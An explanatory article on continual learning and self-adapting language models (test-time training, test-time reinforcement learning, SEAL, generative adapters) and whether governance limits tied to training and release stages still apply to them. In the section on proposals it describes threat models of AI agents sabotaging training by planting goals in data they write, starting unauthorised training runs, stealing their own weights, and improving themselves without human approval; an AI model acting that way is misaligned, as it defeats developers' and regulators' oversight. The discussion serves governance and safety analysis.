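# Continual learning, self-adapting models and limits tied to stages of AI development

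## The stages of AI development and the human decisions attached to them

In continual learning, an AI system keeps learning after it enters use, and its past experience shapes its later behaviour. Most large AI models do not learn this way. Their developers train, test and release them, then leave them unchanged until the next version is ready. Many proposals for keeping people in charge of AI development rely on this sequence. They are stage-based limits, meaning rules that attach a human decision or a prohibition to a named step in building a model, such as starting a training run or releasing the result. Some amount to human reservations, which are decisions that only a person may take, whatever an AI system can do.

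Researchers have begun to build models that write their own training data or change themselves while in use, which makes the stages of development harder to tell apart. Whether limits tied to those stages still work depends on the assumptions behind them about how a model is made. We can see those assumptions by following an ordinary model from its data to its users.

### One model, from data to user

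A language model of the kind behind a chatbot is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Together, the weights determine the model's output. Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples of weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network produces useful output, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, which developers can test, release or go back to.

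Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because its makers published almost everything about it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released this family of language models in November 2025 and describes it as a transparent pipeline "from data to deployment" (Ai2, 2025). The larger version has 32 billion weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the models were made.

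The team first gathered and cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), removed duplicates, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from it. At this stage, people decide which sources to use and what to leave out. Developers also filter out harmful content, private information and dangerous knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so they decide some of what a model should be unable to do before they train it.

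Next came pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text and a training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. For the large Olmo 3, this first phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 specialised processors, then another 35 days on 1,024. The start of pretraining is an attractive place for a rule because somebody has to commit a cluster of that size. Pretraining is also expensive and usually the most computationally intensive part of the work, and a regulator can in principle count the processors.

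The team then ran two shorter stages. In the first, midtraining, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each improved the model's mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team merged the resulting models and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. The second stage took about a day and taught the model to handle longer documents.

All this produced a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues first trained theirs on worked examples with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a scoring program rewards good answers. This took about nine days, and the team ran each step several times with different settings. A rule about "training" also covers this work on the usual definition. The *International Scientific Report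 on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counts both pretraining and later fine-tuning as ways of training a model. At this stage, people decide how the model should behave, such as which answers count as better and which requests it should refuse.

Evaluation means testing a checkpoint for what it can do and how it behaves. The Olmo 3 team evaluated models throughout development, though accounts of AI development often describe evaluation as a test that a model must pass after training. The team also tested small trial models to settle choices about the large one. The last evaluation came about 56 days after training started. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost up to that point at $2.75 million, assuming a price of two dollars per processor-hour.

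Release is the decision to make the model available to people outside the developer. Ai2 published the weights for anyone to download, while many companies keep theirs and sell access. Deployment is the use of the model in a product. Here developers add components such as a user interface or content filters, a step the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls system integration. Ai2 also opened a public demo, which Interconnects' *Olmo 3* post linked on the day of release. When a visitor types a question there, the computer runs it through the network and returns an answer. This process is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Ai2 approved the release of the checkpoint, but nobody there approves each answer.

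Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning and published the improved result as a new checkpoint, Olmo 3.1. People have updated most large models this way, by ordering another training run, testing the result and replacing the old version.

### Two proposals that rely on these steps

In March 2024 a group of scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and the West. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, or things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 expert signatories to the statement. Under the first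 red line, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and this extends to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

The wording restricts what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could improve itself unaided would be over the line even before it tried. It also requires both human approval and human assistance. Assistance means taking part in the work, so a person who merely clicks a button to let a model retrain itself has arguably given only approval. The signatories did not specify how much help is enough or how large a change counts as an improvement, but they called for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.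 They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice, specified that developers owe this demonstration to domestic authorities.

A year after Beijing, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) took up the red line and noted that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Its proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policy. The paper sets two thresholds, which it describes as communication tools rather than triggers for action, and makes two recommendations for each.

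A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has reached this point if losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even where agents do the training and testing. Clymer and colleagues were concerned about sabotage, such as an agent planting dangerous goals in training data it writes. Developers should also have tools that catch agents badly misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

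Agents cross the second threshold if they can quickly, say within a year, bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By the time agents cross this threshold, developers should rapidly disclose emerging dangers to their home governments and be able to stop outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software.

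One of the two routes to this threshold, called recursive learning, is directly relevant to continual learning. A model generates training data, trains on it, becomes better at generating such data, and repeats the process, while the learning method stays fixed. Clymer and colleagues call this a speculative hypothesis and say they are highly uncertain that it would bring rapid improvement.

Their four recommendations do not define approval. They ask developers to understand, detect, disclose and secure, which may well be more useful than a sign-off, but neither this nor later appeals have closed the gap they noticed in the red line. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, would forbid organisations to initiate fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".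 It replaces prior approval with a standing power to intervene. In the same month, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, called for a new approach to regulating automated AI development, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Approval still has supporters. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who had a model rewrite some of its own weights, want a person to approve every model made this way, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

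### Four assumptions

Limits tied to stages of AI development depend on four assumptions about how models are made. Proposals for these limits rarely state the assumptions, because the ordinary pipeline satisfies them.

1. Training is an identifiable event. An observer can tell when a model is training and when it is only answering questions.
2. Someone starts it. A person or an organisation orders the run, and a regulator can therefore address that person, ask for a reason and refuse.
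3. Training yields a fixed object. The weights that evaluators test are the weights that users receive.
4. The developer releases that object at a definite point, with a before, in which it is possible to say no, and an after.

Different rules depend on different assumptions. A register of training runs depends on the first assumption, because a government cannot register what it cannot identify. The notion of an *unauthorised* run also depends on the second, because it makes sense only if some runs are ordered by a person entitled to order them. A developer's proof that a system will not cross a red line depends on the third, since otherwise the proof concerns a model that no longer exists. Testing before release depends on the third and fourth. The power to monitor and halt, as in the Rome text, depends less on the last two, since somebody can watch a changing system and switch it off.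 But the text's prohibition applies to whoever "initiates" the process, so it still requires a beginning and a person who began it.

The assumptions can also fail one at a time. Suppose a company's servers retrain a chatbot every night on the day's conversations, using a timer that an engineer set years ago. Each run is easy to identify, and each morning's model stays the same until evening. But no one specifically decided to start last night's run, and the red line does not settle whether the engineer's original decision counts as approval of it.

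Even the ordinary pipeline is less orderly than the list. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 presents development as a series of distinct stages. The 2026 report keeps the stages but adds that in practice they "often overlap in an iterative manner". The interim report of 2024 had already noted that developers continually update many systems after deployment. Most of these updates leave the assumptions largely intact, because people still order each training run and can test the resulting checkpoint. The fourth assumption is the weakest, because companies use models internally before releasing them, so a check at release comes after the first use. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes tested models only before external deployment and had no mechanism for tracking models already in use inside a laboratory.

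### Three levels of continual learning

How much more trouble continual learning causes depends on where the system stores what it learns. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*.

The most familiar kind of learning happens within a session. A user tells a chatbot at the start of a conversation that she is a vegetarian, and the recipes it suggests from then on contain no meat. Her message affects later answers only until the session ends, because it is stored in the context window, the text that the model processes when it produces each answer.

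At the next level the system writes to external storage. When the same user comes back a week later, the chatbot still suggests lentils because the software saved a note about her diet and added it to the new conversation. The model has not changed. Transformer compares such a system to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on himself and relies on his notes. This level also includes documents that a system collects and searches, and files of instructions that an agent writes for its own later use.

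At the third level, the system learns by changing its weights. For example, a camera on a production line may use a neural network to sort good parts from bad. When the part changes shape, the software trains the network further on new pictures, and the network uses the updated weights for every later judgement. MVTec, which makes machine-vision software, has developed a continual-learning feature for adapting to changing production conditions, as Automation World reported in *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

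Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all three in one formula. After each exchange the system has an internal state *z*, which may include the conversation so far, stored notes and the weights. Given an input *x*, it draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* keeps its value from release, so the same question always produces the same distribution of answers for every user. In a system that learns, *z* changes with experience, and two initially identical copies diverge as they interact with different people. Testing the released checkpoint then describes only the starting point, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how behaviour changes over time. They leave one-off changes, such as a customer's fine-tuning or a provider's new version, out of their main focus because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. By that standard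 Olmo 3.1 is not an example of continual learning, and it is doubtful that the factory camera is one if an engineer has to start each round.

The levels do not matter equally for stage-based limits. Sessions and stored notes can change a system's behavior considerably without changing its weights, so a rule about training does not cover them. Learning in the weights is training by any definition. If it happens during use, training and inference are no longer separate, and the first assumption fails.

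### Why developers freeze their models

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses earlier abilities or behaviour. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more.

This happens because a network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so old and new skills share the same numbers. If *L*<sub>new</sub> is the model's error on the new material and *L*<sub>old</sub> is its error on the old, a training step changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*<sub>new</sub>, where *η* is a small number that sets the step size. This is the direction that reduces *L*<sub>new</sub> fastest. To a first approximation, the old error then changes by −*η*(∇*L*<sub>old</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>new</sub>).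 If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the old skill improves along with the new one. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old error rises, and training does not correct this because the old material is no longer in the data. Thousands of such steps can wipe out a skill. They can also wipe out a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests if later data do not rehearse it.

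Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old data in with the new, which preserves more but costs more, or by retraining from scratch on everything. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works well for amending recipes but badly for turning the book into a motorcycle manual.

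Developers also freeze models for reasons other than forgetting. If a public chatbot adjusted its weights after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could train it to be racist, and with enough updates well-meaning users would probably erode its earlier training too. A frozen model is also easier to vouch for because earlier test results still apply. So developers have kept control of learning. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained in March 2026 that all learning happens before deployment and under human control, with teams of experts collecting data and rebuilding models when conditions change, as The Indian Express reported in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. This arrangement, which owes a good deal to the technical problem of forgetting, has been very convenient for anyone who wants a person to approve each change.

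That difficulty may be easing. In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method for moving what a language model learns in use into its lasting weights during scheduled offline periods. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model lost almost nothing of earlier languages while learning new ones in sequence. The method still works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define. Like the timer-driven chatbot, such a system might satisfy some of the four assumptions and break others.

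## Experiments in which models train themselves while in use

Some experiments change a model's weights in response to the question it is about to answer, whereas the Google Research method waits for an offline period.

### Training on the question at hand

The general name for this is test-time training. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, set it out as a short procedure. A model begins with weights *θ*<sub>0</sub>. When an input *d* arrives, software derives a small set of training examples *D* from it, for instance by hiding part of the input so that the model has to fill it in. A few training steps then lower the model's total error on those examples, which gives new weights:

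*θ*<sub>d</sub> = arg min<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>*e* ∈ *D*</sub> *L*(*e*; *θ*)

The model answers with the new weights, *θ*<sub>d</sub>. The system then either discards them and returns to *θ*<sub>0</sub>, or keeps them as the starting point for next time. Akyürek and colleagues discard them.

The idea is older than language models. In 1992 Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described local learning, in which a program adjusts itself to the neighbourhood of each test case. Thorsten Joachims's transductive learning (1999) also lets the learner look at the test inputs before it settles on a hypothesis. Yu Sun and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks for images in 2020. Akyürek and colleagues write that such methods "inherently blur the line between training and inference", and the first of the four assumptions depends on that distinction.

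Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as mirroring a shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right.

A handful of worked examples seemed too few to train on, so the team generated more from them. With four pairs, the software makes four practice puzzles, each of which hides one pair's output for the model to produce from the other three pairs. It makes more by shuffling the order of the examples and by flipping, rotating or recolouring the grids, which still follow one common rule after these changes. The team capped the set at 250 examples per puzzle. The model then trained a new adapter for a small number of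 steps. To answer, it solved several flipped and rotated versions of the puzzle, and the software reversed the flips and rotations in its answers and chose the final answer by vote.

With 8 billion weights, the model solved 53.0% of the public validation puzzles, more than earlier open-source neural methods had. Combined with a system that writes small programs to solve puzzles, it reached 61.9%, about the average human score. On a sample of 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved roughly six times as many with test-time training as without. Much of this gain came from the flips, rotations and colour swaps the team used to build the practice set. Without them, the model solved 16 fewer of the 80 puzzles. The team had already fine-tuned its models on synthetic puzzles in the ordinary way, so test-time training was not the only reason for these scores.

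Discarding what a model learns after each task is sometimes more accurate than keeping it and sometimes less. When a single adapter served all 80 ARC puzzles, the model solved seven fewer than when each puzzle had its own. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, and a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Developers who care only about accuracy will therefore decide case by case.

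### Networks that update themselves as they read

In some architectures, the update is part of reading. A recurrent network works through a text piece by piece and carries along a running summary, its hidden state. Akyürek and colleagues mention a line of research that treats this state as a set of weights and each revision of it as a training step on a memory task. In the simplest version the state is a matrix *W*. Each new token supplies a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, which is the content to file under that label. The error is ‖*Wk* − *v*‖², and one training step on it changes the state to

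*W* − *η*(*Wk* − *v*)*k*<sup>T</sup>

The step size *η* includes a constant factor. After this step, the network's output for *k* is closer to *v*. Ordinary training has already fixed how the network computes its keys and values, so the designers still determine how it learns, although the text determines what it learns.

A register of training events would need an entry for every word here. It seems more sensible to treat *W* as working memory, since it does the same job as an ordinary chatbot's context window and usually resets with each new text. But if a product saved *W* and reloaded it the next day, *W* would hold lasting experience and would no longer be just working memory.

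### Rewards without an answer key

Unlike ARC puzzles, most questions that people ask a model don't include solved examples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to apply reinforcement learning to such questions. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer a question *x* many times, 64 in the main experiments, and provisionally treats the most frequent answer, *y*\*, as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with *y*\* and 0 otherwise, and training raises the expected reward.

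The expected reward equals the probability that the model gives the answer *y*\*, so training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. Whether this helps depends on whether that answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over dozens of mistakes. The vote then picks the right answer, and training makes the model give it more reliably. But if the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time and is right 30% of the time, training teaches it the mistake. The measured reward rises in both cases, so one cannot tell from the reward alone whether the model is learning the right answer.

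The method seems to have usually worked well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. It also became more accurate than a majority vote of the original model, which might have been expected to be the upper limit. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, because the provisional answer keys improve as the model does. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model had not merely settled on answers to particular questions.

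The gains were much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the same Qwen model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before the training and none afterwards. These runs were very unlike a chatbot pausing to think. The team trained each model on a whole benchmark at once, with 80 passes over the AIME problems on eight specialised processors, and then tested it on the same problems. "Test time" here means that the model was trained on the test questions without the answers. The new weights stayed in place after the run.

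Later work has focused on the unreliability of majority voting. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to produce a majority for a different answer. Taking more samples corrects the second problem but worsens the first, because the wrong answer then wins more consistently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when no answer has a clear lead. It proposes accepting a majority answer only under strict conditions and otherwise training the model away from answers that look wrong. Many groups have proposed such fixes, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods still rely on how often the model gives an answer. None of them use information from outside the model, so they are unlikely to correct mistakes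 that the model makes confidently and consistently.

### A model trained for a single problem

When a program can measure how good a solution is, its score can serve as a stronger kind of reward. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one research problem at a time. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and a training step adjusted an adapter. When the task was to write fast code, the score was the inverse of the code's running time, or zero if the code gave wrong results.

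Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that will meet many problems. Here one excellent attempt was worth more than thousands of good ones. Take a program whose best known version runs in 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 may require a breakthrough, yet it hardly changes the average. The team therefore trained on a different objective,

*J*<sub>β</sub>(*θ*) = E<sub>*s*</sub>[log E<sub>*a*</sub>[e<sup>*βR*(*s*,*a*)</sup>]],

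where *s* is an earlier solution that the model starts from, *a* is its attempt to improve on it and *R* is the reward. Each attempt influences training in proportion to e<sup>*βR*</sup>. If *β* is 3, an attempt with reward 2 counts about 20 times as much as one with reward 1, and as *β* grows the objective approaches the single best reward. A search rule picked the starting points. It favoured solutions that had already led to good ones, while neglected solutions kept some chance.

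The method set records on several problems. One, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, concerns splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal sets so that no single difference between members of the two sets occurs too often. The best human bound on the answer was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a search system that prompts models with frozen weights, had lowered it to 0.380924, and the new method lowered it to 0.380876. On a competition task to write fast code for graphics processors, the method's program took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On an older chip, it took less than half the time of the best human program, although the reward had never measured speed on that chip.

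To find out how much the weight changes contributed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the same model 25,600 attempts at each problem with its weights frozen. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model scored 0.380906, beating AlphaEvolve by more than a third of the trained model's margin. On the graphics code it did far worse than the trained model, at 5,390 microseconds. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, since the trained model could also build on its earlier solutions. A frozen system that did reuse solutions also fell short of the trained model, but a length limit cut off many of its answers. Training did not always produce a record. On a second type of graphics code, the trained model did no better than the top human entry, and on one inequality AlphaEvolve's bound remained the best.

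Such a run returns the highest-scoring solution, and the model that found it has no further use. The paper notes that "there is no separate deployment phase". A check before release would therefore have only a bound or a piece of code to examine. A run cost about $500, compared with the $2.75 million estimated for Olmo 3, so a register with a high computing threshold would not list it either. The organizers of the graphics competition reviewed the winning code and found it well made, but cautioned that its reduced numerical precision, which the task allowed, might cause trouble in full workloads. When the model is disposable, inspecting its output in this way may be the more useful check.

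*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model during the search. This model proposes changes in plain language, and a stronger model with frozen weights writes the code. Earlier tests of the stronger model remain valid for its weights, but the small model now decides what the stronger one works on.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In all these experiments, researchers decided how the model should learn. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model decide part of this itself. In their system, SEAL, a model writes self-edits, which are training data and sometimes training instructions for changing its own weights. They compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

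SEAL consists of two loops. The inner loop makes one change. The model receives some material *C*, such as an encyclopedia passage, and writes a self-edit SE. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then turns the weights *θ* into *θ*′:

*θ*′ ← SFT(*θ*, SE)

The outer loop teaches the model to write self-edits that work. It needs a test *τ* for each piece of material, for instance questions about the passage with known answers. The reward is

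*r*(SE, *τ*, *θ*<sub>t</sub>) = 1 if training on SE improves the model's performance on *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a piece of material *C* and its test *τ* from the collection.
2. Have the current model, with weights *θ*<sub>t</sub>, write a self-edit from *C*.
3. Fine-tune on the self-edit to get *θ*<sub>t</sub>′.
4. Give the changed model the test *τ*.
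5. Compute the reward from its answers.
6. Use the reward to update *θ*<sub>t</sub> to *θ*<sub>t+1</sub>, so that the model writes more self-edits like the successful ones.

The sixth step is harder than it looks. The reward depends on what happens to the model after a whole round of fine-tuning, and no usable gradient leads back through that round to the words of the self-edit. The team treated the reward as a fixed number instead. For *N* pieces of material with *M* self-edits each, the gradient of the loss is then approximately

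−(1/*NM*) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *r*<sub>ij</sub> ∇ log *p*(SE<sub>ij</sub> | *C*<sub>i</sub>).

Self-edits with reward 0 drop out of the sum, so the training reduces to plain fine-tuning on the self-edits that worked, a method called ReST<sup>EM</sup>. Two other, more complex reinforcement-learning methods proved unstable. New self-edits are also needed as the model changes, because one that helped an earlier version may not help the current one.

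#### Learning facts from a passage

For the first experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions about them. Models normally see the passage when they answer, but here Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without it, so it could succeed only if its weights held the facts. The model wrote a list of implications of each passage and trained an adapter on the passage and the list. The reinforcement learning ran for two rounds of 50 passages, and the test used 200 other passages with 974 questions. The team also tried training on all 200 passages at once.

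| Training material | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Having the model write implications of the passage accounted for 6.2 points of the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, and reinforcement learning accounted for the other 7.3. In the single-passage test, SEAL's lead over the material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was about seven questions, which is too few to be strong evidence that SEAL's material is better. The lead is clearer with 200 passages.

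In an appendix, the team reports that the untrained model scored 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, and 49.3% when asked for a *long* list of implications. Both scores beat SEAL's headline result, so changing one line of the prompt helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning had. Reinforcement learning on top of these better prompts still taught the model to write better material for itself. It raised the rewriting version to 55.6%, while the long list gained the least, at 2.5 points.

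#### Choosing how to train on a puzzle

In the second experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose the settings for its own training. The experiment used the ARC puzzles and the practice-set method of Akyürek and colleagues. After seeing a puzzle's worked examples, the model chose whether to use each of four kinds of extra examples, which tokens to learn from, how large the training steps should be and how many times to go through the data. It was then trained with those settings.

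After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% without it. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its context window and its weights stayed fixed. Zweiger and colleagues trained on only 11 puzzles and tested on 8, with five self-edits per test puzzle, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40, and those 40 results are not independent. They had also selected the puzzles because this model could solve them with the best hand-tuned settings, so those settings, which the paper calls the oracle, necessarily scored 100%. In the earlier study, a single configuration had worked across the puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to pick sensible settings from a short list, but it provides little evidence of how the model would do on puzzles in general.

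#### Forgetting, cost and the answer key

In the earlier tests, the model had started over for each passage. To see how changes accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues gave it eight passages in sequence, had it write and apply a self-edit for each one, and tested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated, but did not collapse. The training had not rewarded the model for remembering, and the team suggests that a penalty for losing earlier knowledge could help. Eight passages is a short test, since a model in daily use would encounter more than that in a morning.

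Checking one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to fine-tune a model and then test it. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits each and three repetitions required 750 trials, or about six hours on two high-end processors. Every passage also needed questions with reliable answers. People had written these for SQuAD, but most text lacks them.

In the main experiments, SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, as *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) points out, although Zweiger and colleagues call the weight updates persistent. The model keeps only its improved skill at writing self-edits, which the outer loop trains into it. The exception is the forgetting test, where the weight updates do carry over.

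### Letting the model write the instructions as well

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write its own instructions for making training data instead of telling it to list implications. The model also chose the size of the training steps and other settings. In one variant, it could consult an archive of the best and worst instructions so far.

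Cheong and colleagues reran SEAL's original prompts for comparison, which makes their study the closest thing to an independent replication. The prompt asking for implications scored below 30% in every round, about ten points under SEAL's figures. The prompt asking for rewriting got worse with each round of self-training, falling from 50.3% to 40.7%. This is not a clean failure to replicate, because they left the original passage out of the training data, used a newer model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, kept settings tuned for the old model, selected two winning self-edits per passage instead of one, and had a different model grade the answers. They suspect that the passage may have kept the model stable, and that training repeatedly on its own writing made it drift. If they are right, some of SEAL's improvement came from training on the original passage.

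The model's own instructions did no better than the best human ones. Without the archive, accuracy stayed around 28%. With it, accuracy fell to 4.4% on the first attempt because the model had chosen training steps so large that they ruined the copy it was changing. The model then used the bad result in the archive to correct the setting, and accuracy reached 45.1% two rounds later before falling to 36.5%. The instructions it proposed within a single round also became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale that runs up to 1. Most were blends of two examples that people had put into the archive at the start. The first attempt did no lasting harm because the system had applied it to a clone. A system that edited its only copy would have needed a saved checkpoint to recover.

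### Turning a document into an adapter in one pass

All the methods described so far need a training loop when new material arrives, which takes at least seconds and often hours. *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a second network in advance. This network reads a document once and produces an adapter, which the system adds to the weights of a frozen language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

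The generator works on the activations inside the language model, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. For a chunk of text, the matrix *H* holds one row of these numbers per token. The system keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero, and with each new chunk it computes

*S* ← *S* + *A*<sub>2</sub>*H*<sup>T</sup>*HB*<sub>1</sub>, then Δ*W* = *A*<sub>1</sub> norm(*S*) *B*<sub>2</sub>.

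The product *H*<sup>T</sup>*H* records which features of the text occur together. The four matrices *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> do not change after the generator is trained, and the norm step keeps the result from exploding or vanishing. Δ*W* is the change to a layer's weights. Because *S* has a fixed size of about a million numbers per layer, the system can keep taking in text without storing the text itself.

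Chen and colleagues trained the generator to compress passages into adapters, which the language model then had to use to reproduce or continue the passage. They used a billion tokens of web text for this, then trained the generator on question answering and other tasks. The finished generator has about 500 million weights and produces adapters of about 32 million. On StreamingQA, a test of facts from news articles, with up to 32,000 tokens of text to absorb, the adapted model scored only 31.5 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, though a model fine-tuned on the same documents scored 19.5. With short documents, the method did almost as well as showing the model the text. For remembering a user's past conversations, it was competitive with rereading the full history and needed about a quarter of the computation and memory.

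This is hard to square with the idea that every change in a model's weights is the result of training. When the document arrives, the generator produces the adapter in one pass through a network, the same kind of computation that produces an ordinary answer, with no examples, error to reduce or gradient. All the training took place earlier, when people built the generator. A rule triggered by training runs would apply to that run but to none of the adapters made afterwards.

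### Who decided what, and how long it lasted

The methods differ in how much they let the model decide. The table lists who controlled each choice when the weights changed.

| Method | Training material | Settings | Judge of success | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on ARC (Akyürek and colleagues) | The puzzle's examples, multiplied by a fixed recipe | Researchers | The puzzle's own worked examples | One puzzle |
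| Test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo and colleagues) | The model's answers to questions that researchers picked | Researchers | The model's majority vote | Remains after the run |
| Training on one research problem (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | The model's attempts | Researchers | A scoring program | One problem; the solution remains |
| SEAL on SQuAD (Zweiger and colleagues) | The model, at a person's request | Researchers | Questions and answers by people | One episode; the skill of writing self-edits remains |
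| SEAL on ARC (Zweiger and colleagues) | The puzzle's examples, multiplied as the model chose | The model, from a menu | The puzzle's known solution | One episode; the skill of choosing settings remains |
| Self-written instructions (Cheong and colleagues) | The model, including the request | Mostly the model | Questions and answers by people | One episode; the skill of writing self-edits remains |
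| Document to adapter (Chen and colleagues) | Whoever supplies the document | Fixed when researchers trained the generator | None at the time of use | As long as the system stores the adapter |

Researchers started each run in these experiments. In a product, a user's question or document would start the weight change, and the user might not know it. The second assumption would then be as doubtful as it was for the chatbot on a timer.

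People also supplied most of the judging. The Beijing red line requires human assistance as well as approval, and SEAL still depended on such assistance because it could not have improved without questions and answers that people wrote. The SEAL paper treats this as a limitation and suggests that the model could draft its own test questions while it still has the passage in view. A majority vote can already replace an answer key. A system that combined the two methods would write its own training material and test questions and grade its own answers, so people would no longer be assisting in any obvious sense.

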